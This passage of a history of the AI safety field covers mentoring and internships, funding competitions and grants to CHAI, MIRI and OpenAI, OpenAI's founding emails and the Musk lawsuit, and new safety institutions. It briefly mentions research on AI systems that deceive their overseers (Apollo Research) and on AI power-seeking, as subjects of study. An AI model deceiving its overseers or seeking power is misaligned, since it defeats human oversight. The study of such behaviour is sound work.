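Workshops and summer programmes introduced readers to one another. In 2015, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality began a summer fellowship of about three weeks for potential researchers. Nanda went to the European Summer Program on Rationality, a camp for teenagers, when he was 17 or 18. He remembers its ideas about ambition and clear thinking and the friends he made there, rather than any technical training.

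An internship was the first chance to do research. In March 2017, FHI was looking for interns in reinforcement learning and AI safety, which MIRI (2017) announced in its newsletter. After an internship, people could take a job if one of the few employers was hiring, or do a doctorate under a professor who would at least tolerate the subject.

### Krueger in Montreal and Oxford

Krueger followed these steps early and partly out of order. He started at Reed College in Oregon in 2007, where a fellow student persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in history. Reed had no computer science department at the time. He took every course related to AI that he could find and concluded that nobody knew how to build real AI. In late 2012, when he was giving up on a career as a musician and considering graduate school in half a dozen subjects, he happened to watch Geoffrey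 Hinton's online course on neural networks. He had thought human-level AI was about a century away, but now thought it was about two decades away, and he decided that afternoon to join a deep learning group.

Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of extinction. He must mean academic machine learning, since MIRI's staff had been working on that risk for a decade. Even that narrower claim can't be checked.

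David Krueger learned deep learning as a graduate student in Montreal, where he worked with the professors Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to *Portrait of David Scott Krueger* by Mila, the Quebec institute to which the Montreal group belongs. None of them was an AI safety researcher, and Bengio had argued with him at length about whether AI safety was a real problem. Krueger went to Oxford for help with safety research, as an intern under Evans in 2016.

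Evans had finished his own doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology only the year before. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), FLI had recommended a $227,212 grant for his project. He wanted AI systems to learn people's values from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to reach their goals, so a program using these methods would conclude that someone who keeps failing to quit smoking wants to smoke.

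Krueger and Evans wrote *Active Reinforcement Learning* with Jan Leike of FHI and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that December, and posted it online four years later (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020). They considered a program that sees its reward only if it accepts a deduction from its total. Measuring the reward at every step can be impractical, for example when a person has to judge the program's behaviour or when it takes an expensive medical test to find out whether a treatment worked. *Concrete Problems* had suggested experiments in which a program would see its true score only occasionally, and Krueger and colleagues let the program choose when to see it.

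In the simplest version, the program plays one of several slot machines in each round. It wants to lose as little as possible compared with always playing the best machine and never paying to look. Over *n* rounds its expected loss, or regret, is

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

where *μ*\* is the average payout of the best machine, *R*ₜ is the payout in round *t*, *c* is the price of looking, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the program looks and 0 if it doesn't. In one of their tests the best machine paid 0.7 on average and the next best 0.5, the game lasted 10,000 rounds, and a look cost 2. Settling on the second-best machine for the whole game would cost 2,000, as much as a thousand looks.

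The best strategy is to look for a while and then never look again, because information becomes less useful as fewer rounds remain. It is hard to decide when to stop. A program that considers only the next look will usually stop too early, because one more result rarely changes which machine seems best, so each look appears worthless even when fifty would be valuable. Krueger and colleagues' rule has the program estimate how many looks it would take to change which machine seems best, and pay for them only if their total cost is small enough compared with the expected loss from stopping now.

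This rule never quite beat the other methods in their tests, but it coped better whether the penalty for looking was small or large, while some of the others did badly in one of those cases. They also tried programs that move through a series of situations, where looking is pointless in any situation the program will pass through whatever it does. The results were modest, and they called the work preliminary. But it gave Krueger a publication on overseeing AI systems, written with three people who took the reason for overseeing them seriously.

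### The people Evans mentored

Evans's website, *Owain Evans*, lists the people he has mentored and their jobs in 2025. Twelve of them are from 2016 to 2018, and ten of those twelve wrote something with him.

| Year | Person | Joint work with Evans | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | David Krueger | Paying to see rewards | Assistant professor, Mila |
| 2016 | Daniel Filan | Online book on modelling agents | Senior research manager, MATS |
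| 2016 | David Abel | Human guidance of learning programs | Google DeepMind |
| 2016 | John Salvatier | All three of the above, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers | Independent researcher |
| 2017 | William Saunders | Human intervention to make learning safe | Anthropic |
| 2017 | Girish Sastry | Human intervention to make learning safe | Independent, formerly OpenAI |
| 2017 | Chris Cundy | Predicting people's considered judgments | FAR AI |
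| 2017 | Ryan Carey | Predicting people's considered judgments | Optiver, a trading firm |
| 2017 | Neal Jean | None listed | Head of Beacons, a start-up |
| 2018 | Zac Kenton | Predicting people's considered judgments | Google DeepMind |
| 2018 | Tom McGrath | Predicting people's considered judgments | Goodfire, an interpretability company |
| 2018 | Richard Ngo | None listed | Independent, formerly OpenAI |

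Four was a lot for one postdoctoral researcher in 2016, when the field was so small. Seven to nine years later, Carey and Jean had clearly gone into other work. Most of the others were still in AI research or helping to train researchers, though a job at Google DeepMind may not involve safety.

This is an unusually high rate for a group of interns, but the mentoring may not have caused it, because Evans could choose people who were able and already committed. Krueger, for example, had chosen his career with AI safety in mind four years before he came to Oxford. Still, the list includes people who left, so it is better evidence about careers than most of what the field has published about itself.

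### Doctoral students as mentors at Berkeley

CHAI, Russell's centre, could offer a doctorate with a supervisor who worked on AI safety, which FHI's interns lacked. Filan was one of its first doctoral students. CHAI also took interns and, because senior people were scarce, had its doctoral students supervise them. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* lists nine interns. Each had a research project, advised by a doctoral student through to publication, and experienced some of what a doctorate would be like.

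Cundy, whom Evans also mentored in 2017, went from CHAI to a doctorate at Stanford. Beth Barnes took a job at DeepMind and later founded METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

Alex Turner, another of the nine, came to alignment through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and became one of the highest-rated contributors to LessWrong. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Oregon State University on how to keep AI systems from seeking power, the danger Omohundro and Bostrom had described. He then returned to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher and went on to Google DeepMind. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner has since resigned over DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon. In an interview with Shapira for a podcast about the risk of AI catastrophe, Turner said that alignment research was going better than he had expected.

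By 2020 the people mentored in 2016 were mentoring others. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists eight interns who worked remotely, including Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate who studied whether neural networks divide into separate modules. It names his mentor only as "Daniel", but this was almost certainly Filan, whom Evans had mentored and who later published with Casper on the same question. At Harvard, Casper helped another student, Max Nadeau, learn practical machine learning. Nadeau had worried about human-level AI since high school without knowing that anyone worked on it. He now helps decide which technical AI safety projects are funded by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

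An internship could be valuable even if it produced little useful research. Nanda turned down an offer from a trading firm and spent the year after his degree, in 2020 and 2021, interning at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI. He considers his theoretical work at FHI useless and his work at DeepMind not very important. The CHAI internship was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and he calls it a bit of a mess. But he finished the year convinced that AI safety was a real career with realistic jobs. Anthropic then hired him, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, became his mentor.

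### What people said had influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had brought them to the field. The team that ran the surveys also makes grants for recruiting and training people, which it calls capacity-building grants, and it wanted to know whether they had worked. Respondents included staff of AI companies and of policy and research organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

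In one question, respondents were asked to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career. The team sorted the 2023 answers from 329 respondents by hand. Some of the results follow.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
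| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups, which are student clubs for effective altruism or AI safety, ranked above any single author. Books and blogs also mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Bostrom, Ord, the philosopher Peter Singer and the blogger Scott Alexander together received 101 mentions, although one person could name several.

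The survey is a poor guide to 2016 because it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when there were many more student groups and programmes to mention. A survey of the field in 2016 would have produced a different list, probably with many more mentions of LessWrong. The capacity-building team member who published the results also thinks that before 2023 far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often discover it directly.

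The funder also chose the sample, and it found some respondents through the organisations whose influence it was measuring. Someone recruited through a student group is more likely to be on that group's mailing list than someone who just applied for a job. Respondents also knew who was asking, and some may have hoped for a grant. The team acknowledges these problems and says it tries to correct for them in its own use of the data.

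It is harder to correct for the people the survey left out. It went to people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it missed those who joined a student group and lost interest, or worked in AI safety for three years and left. Carey and Jean appear on Evans's list but would probably not have been in Open Philanthropy's sample. Suppose one group turned five of its ten members into researchers and another turned five of its thousand. If all ten researchers named their group, the two groups would look equally successful in the survey.

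The team member also published nine career histories, and acknowledges that they are cherry-picked. Two of the nine people work for Coefficient Giving. Another leads MATS and a fourth works for 80,000 Hours, both of which the team funds. The histories still help to show how recruitment happens. Very often, somebody in the field noticed a student and asked them to do something specific. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers that older students at Harvard kept pressing him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman gives much of the credit for his job at the non-profit Redwood Research to a talk with its head in a hot tub at a student retreat. A personal grant removed Hobbhahn's last excuse for not trying.

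How much such encouragement adds depends on what would have happened without it. The funder argues for capacity-building on the grounds that a researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career in the field has nearly doubled his or her own contribution. But Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who cared about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. A colleague, Julian Hazell, thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. Bringing someone into the field for a forty-year career adds eighty times as much work as bringing the same person in six months early. Survey respondents were asked what had influenced them, but their answers can't distinguish these cases well because few people know what they would have done otherwise.

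### From mentors to programmes

By 2018 there were more interested students than FHI, MIRI and CHAI could take, and other people began to organise training. The first AI Safety Camp met on Gran Canaria in April of that year. Volunteers ran it, and participants worked on research problems in small teams, so it needed few senior researchers. In the same year, Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning, with a first class of seven. It funded students who already had a university place and a supervisor, so it helped the field get started in good departments but didn't help students who couldn't find a supervisor.

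MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) addressed that problem most directly, by matching people early in their careers with established researchers who supervise them on a project. Full-time students at Stanford started it on the side. Ryan Kidd, a physics doctoral student in Australia who ran his university's effective altruism group, joined the pilot after FHI and another institute had rejected him. The independent researcher John Wentworth became his mentor. While still a participant, Kidd sent the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they asked him to join them. He has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022.

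Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to attend MATS in early 2023, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. There he decided that the greatest danger was AI systems that deceive their overseers, and that nobody was testing for this. He founded Apollo Research to test for such deception, and says it would not exist without MATS, where he also found some of its first staff. Another programme, ARENA, teaches the engineering skills for alignment research in a London course lasting several weeks. One teacher can teach many students at once, which is impossible with research supervision.

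Evans mentored four people in 2016 and ten in 2023, according to his list. By 2025, seven of those ten were at Anthropic, Apollo, Redwood or a government AI safety institute, and one was at the software company Salesforce. People from the older programmes also work in the new ones. Filan is on the staff of MATS, and Krueger is one of its mentors, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. As a professor at Cambridge, before he returned to Montreal, Krueger had seven doctoral students and let them drive their own research, as he explained in *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. FHI, where he had been an intern, closed on 16 April 2024, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*.

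Transformer reported in late 2025 or later that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in had become nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Over roughly the same period, McAleese's counts of technical researchers rose from about 300 to about 600. Even if both of his figures are quite inaccurate, the number of people who wanted to be trained grew several times faster than the number who could train them. Some of the new applicants may have been less serious than those of 2022, and many probably applied to other programmes as well, so this comparison somewhat overstates the shortage of trainers.

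Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety was a very hot topic and that academia was "not hurting for students". In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some language researchers had moved into mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how neural networks produce their answers, because students needed supervisors and funders needed people to fund. CHAI later listed only seven mentors who were accepting interns. A shortage of mentors also favours applicants whom a mentor already knows, because checking a stranger takes time.

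Coefficient's capacity-building team had eleven staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI, so money was probably not the main constraint. A member of the team argued that many people whom research organisations were about to hire would do more good by founding or running training programmes. This would create more places, but it would also reduce the supply of future mentors if those people would otherwise have become experienced researchers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, doubted that many of them could found such an organisation, though he thought those who could should seriously consider it. He also conceded that anyone who had advised against working on MATS in its early days had been wrong. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt preferred that researchers stay in research and spend more of their time helping others into the field, which is roughly what Evans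 was doing in 2016.

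## Grants, new institutions and closures after 2015

The grant that FLI recommended for Evans came from the first funding competition for academic research on AI safety. Elon Musk provided most of the money. On 15 January 2015, less than two weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, CSER (2015) reported that he had given FLI $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Most of it was for technical work, and the rest was for other fields such as economics, law and ethics.

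### FLI's competition of 2015

FLI offered $6 million of Musk's money in the first round to research teams and anyone who wanted to found a centre for policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 teams applied. FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over three years, as Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* (2015).

Open Philanthropy contributed the last $1,186,000. Its staff read proposals and attended the meeting where the review panel chose the winners. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes both what went well and what went badly. The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). That left an average of about $150,000 for each of the other 36 teams, which would pay for roughly one doctoral student over three years.

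Some grant winners already belonged to the small field. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Oxford and Cambridge received funding for a joint policy centre. Bostrom told the press that the centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Other winners were established academics who had not worked in the field before. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon proposed to develop AI systems that could explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State proposed to help them detect unfamiliar situations, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford proposed to help them estimate their own uncertainty more accurately. Other grants funded projects on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI.

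It is hard to tell how many of these academics the money drew into the subject. Dietterich helped organise the workshop on reliable machine learning a year later, which suggests a lasting interest. But someone who already worked on anomaly detection could apply without changing their research plans much, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere. It valued the competition partly for its effect on morale, since good researchers who applied for grants in a new field and got nothing might not have tried again.

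Musk's conditions required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years, but many applicants had planned projects of one or two years. Funding these projects as proposed would have left part of the third year's money unallocated. Open Philanthropy asked a number of teams to spread their work over a longer period, and most agreed. Its own grant covered shorter projects.

Applicants also had complaints. FLI capped university overheads at 15%, and some researchers did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants wondered whether so little money was worth such a long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were missing from the second round, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason deep learning was under-represented among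 the winners. That was a serious gap in 2015, when deep learning was the fastest-improving part of AI.

The funders knew many of the applicants. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped to run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until that year, now worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy was then part of. His successor at MIRI, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships itself. An independent panel chose the grantees, so the friendships did not necessarily determine who received grants, but a funder would have struggled to find an expert with no friends among the applicants.

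### Why Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 its director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He judged charitable causes by their importance, how much others neglected them, and how much a donor could achieve.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky based his case for the cause's importance on the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident of that figure, but much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected such AI to be good for the world on the whole, but worried that somebody would misuse it, or that a system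 pursuing a badly specified goal would cause a global catastrophe. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on American policy that they more than made up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in time to matter.

Karnofsky considered AI risk neglected because many people worked on AI but few worked on its risks. The organisations working on those risks had little overlap with experienced machine learning researchers. Musk was the only other large private funder he knew of, and Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI. Neglectedness was the easiest of Karnofsky's criteria to satisfy, although he admitted that the AI laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves.

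Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main reservation. He had thought that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Transformative AI might resemble the AI of 2016 if it arrived within 20 years, and talks with researchers had convinced him that there were problems worth working on however long it took. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He also argued that grants would attract more people to the subject, and that these people would be useful later even if their first projects failed. That is a reasonable argument for patience, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because almost any research grant will add people to a field.

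Before announcing the decision, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, particularly seeking out sceptics. Most of the 25 they spoke with had not thought much about the risks and seemed broadly supportive of the plans. This polite interest matches what Krueger remembers from the same year and what Grace found in her survey. A few prominent researchers whom they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and those conversations would probably have challenged the plans most.

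Karnofsky also warned that publicity about AI risk might lead to crude press coverage and then to premature regulation, which he thought would probably do more harm than good at the time. He worried too that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" made up of effective altruists and its closest technical advisers. Four of those advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and influenced Open Philanthropy's view of its three best-known grants.

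### CHAI, MIRI and OpenAI

| | CHAI | MIRI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2016 | 2016 | March 2017 |
| Amount | $5,555,550 over five years | $500,000 over one year | $30 million over three years |
| Per year | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Main reason for the grant | To establish AI safety as an academic subject | MIRI's past influence, and doubt about the funder's own judgment of its research | A seat on the board |
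| Renewal | $11,955,246 over five years (2021) | $3.75 million over three years (2017), then $2,652,500 over two (2019) | None |

CHAI, Stuart Russell's planned centre, was the conventional choice. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. Russell's collaborators included seven professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. He already had about $340,000 from FLI; $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was committed, and he would not announce a centre without much more.

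Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the outcome, because competition was strong and secure funding would help him recruit. It was also investigating how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often involved new academic centres.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. Open Philanthropy's own grant came to $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need at least about $900,000 a year from other sources to reach that level of spending. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied with the centre, since it more than doubled its annual support in 2021, according to Good Ventures'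 *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

MIRI was much harder to judge. It worked outside universities on problems that belonged to no established academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy could find few people who were clearly qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four dealt with how to reason about mathematical statements too difficult to check, the subject of *Logical Induction*, and the fifth dealt with systems that reason about their own computations. Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt reviewed papers, as did eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Dewey, who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

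Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though an outside reviewer praised one paper as difficult work that few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' discussion by comparing the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

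The review had two weaknesses. First, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time to discuss the work in enough depth. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' verdict was poor evidence of how much progress it had made. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but could not think of a better method. Second, only Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result. The outside reviewers never saw it because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

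The four advisers had also just published a research agenda built on modern machine learning, which may have given them a reason to favour that approach. The outside academics had no such reason, but most were no more impressed. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest of the four, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have been enough to hire four to six more researchers. It supported MIRI because MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, had inspired other researchers, and might turn out to be right. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about alignment had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the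 problem, or afraid to be associated with it. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and said that, together with a recent $300,000 donation, it would help to double the research team.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had decided against. A machine learning researcher whom its advisers respected had since written a very favourable review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had so little evidence to judge MIRI by that this one review was enough to change its position. In 2019 a separate committee of effective altruists helped to set the size of a further grant. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research, so outsiders had even less evidence.

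### The $30 million for OpenAI

The third grant was much larger than the first two. It gave OpenAI $10 million a year, more than Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending on AI safety in 2016, although most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, and that Karnofsky join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another director (Open Philanthropy 2017).

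Open Philanthropy expected the partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived soon, the organisations building it would have far more influence than those that only studied its risks. It therefore wanted to be close to a leading developer, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research. Open Philanthropy also believed that safety research would gain prestige if a leading laboratory did it, and that OpenAI would depend less on its support than MIRI or other small non-profits did.

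Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant to OpenAI ends with an unusual disclosure. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers, including these two. The reasoning could still be sound, and many other people in 2017 would have named the same two laboratories. From August of that year, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took most of the old ones off its website.

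Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy of speeding up a dangerous race by funding one of the competitors. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have looked for investors before 2019, when it did. The $30 million was small beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but most of the pledged money never arrived. Musk, the best-known donor, gave $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By that standard Open Philanthropy was a major contributor, and its money probably gave OpenAI more time to do research before it needed investors.

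It is harder to judge whether the board seat was worthwhile. People close to the funder have said that it led to good changes that they cannot discuss for legal reasons. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded a competitor.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about safety

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its announcement, it promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for investors. The statement of purpose in its certificate of incorporation covers public benefit, the distribution of AI technology and open-source software, but does not mention safety.

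Safety comes up more in the founders' emails, which became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and each side released messages that helped its case. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he considered the safest outcome. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and himself. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

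For both men, the danger was mainly who would control the technology. The early messages are much more about Google than about how to make a machine do what its designers want. OpenAI's first answer was to spread AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a mistake, since a dangerous discovery might have to stay secret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, thought so too. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was a good way to recruit people in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

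OpenAI's founders soon disagreed over who should control it. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over general AI, though they had founded OpenAI partly to avoid a dictatorship. Early in 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that year.

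The founders wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, so the emails are good evidence of what they told one another. They are a less reliable record of everything the founders thought, because lawyers chose which ones to release and Altman was trying to win over a rich donor.

The court has not decided what the founders' promises meant. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding. Under the verdict form, jurors who reached that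 conclusion had to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026).

Musk promised to appeal, but other parts of the case were still open, so he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on these claims. He asked for one on 19 May. By mid-August she had not issued it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. (His company xAI did file an appeal, but in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.) His remaining claims are mostly about whether OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. OpenAI has filed counterclaims, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

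### DeepMind's safety team

Some people at DeepMind were worried about AI from the start. Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to agree to set up an ethics board, but Google never published the members' names, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything.

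DeepMind did not have a team of full-time safety researchers until 2016. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had helped found FLI as a doctoral student, joined that year, and Leike moved from FHI. They worked alongside Orseau and, at a distance, Armstrong. Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents had been one of the first results of contact between DeepMind and the older field.

In 2018 DeepMind's safety team divided its subject into three parts. Specification means giving a system the right goal, and robustness means keeping its behaviour within safe limits when something unexpected happens. Assurance means being able to monitor and control the system while it runs. The first two roughly match the division in *Concrete Problems* between a wrong reward and a right reward that still leads to accidents. DeepMind had already set up a separate unit for ethics and social questions in October 2017.

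DeepMind was a more stable employer for safety researchers than OpenAI but gave them less say. DeepMind belonged to a much larger company, while some of OpenAI's safety researchers, especially Amodei, also directed much of its work on making models more capable.

### Cambridge and Asilomar

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in October 2016, with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, which explains Russell's $1.5 million from the same trust. The centre brought in philosophers, historians and social scientists, and its subjects ranged from the nature of intelligence to how stories shape what people expect of AI. Only some of this was AI safety as FHI or MIRI understood it. But the centre gave AI safety a secure place in a university, and unlike CHAI and MIRI, it got its money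 from a traditional academic charity.

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 people discussed a list of principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. These principles went well beyond the open letter of 2015. They called for efforts against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and cooperation among developers so that nobody would cut corners on safety in a race.

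Several thousand people signed the Asilomar principles, and other groups later published more than a dozen sets of their own. Prominent AI researchers were now willing to sign a statement that used the word "existential", which FLI had avoided two years earlier. But the principles had no means of enforcement and did not define what counted as cutting corners. Within a few years, several of the developers represented at Asilomar were competing fiercely.

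### New organisations from 2017

The number of funders grew first. In 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative began to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a job that the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over in 2019. Also in 2017, effective altruists set up the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to focus on grants to individuals. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years, almost twice what it had given OpenAI, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington that would advise governments.

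In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic to build advanced AI models and do safety research on them. Christiano also left OpenAI that year and started the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. Redwood Research, which had existed on a small scale since about 2019, expanded the same year. Anthropic's founders bet, much as Open Philanthropy had in 2017, that people worried about AI should be among those building it, but they did so as owners of a company. Critics objected that Anthropic would be another competitor in the AI race.

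Much of the money depended on cryptocurrency. People who had grown rich from it gave to MIRI in 2017. Tallinn's grants rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, which *Timeline of AI safety* attributes largely to the price of ether. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the FTX Future Fund and led a large investment in Anthropic. FTX and the fund collapsed that November, leaving researchers unsure whether they would get the grants the fund had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

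Governments entered the field in 2023. Britain formed a taskforce on advanced models that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The American government announced its own institute at the same time. Both institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, and both recruited from the small field of 2016. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British one.

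In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even so, a great deal has changed since 2016, when the White House decided that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The British institute now has the largest technical staff on McAleese's list.

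### The groups of 2016 ten years later

CHAI, the Leverhulme Centre and DeepMind's safety team all still exist. CHAI has remained a university centre under Russell, though some of its leading figures have taken jobs in industry. Anca Dragan, one of its founding professors, went on to lead safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. FLI took up campaigning, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did so.

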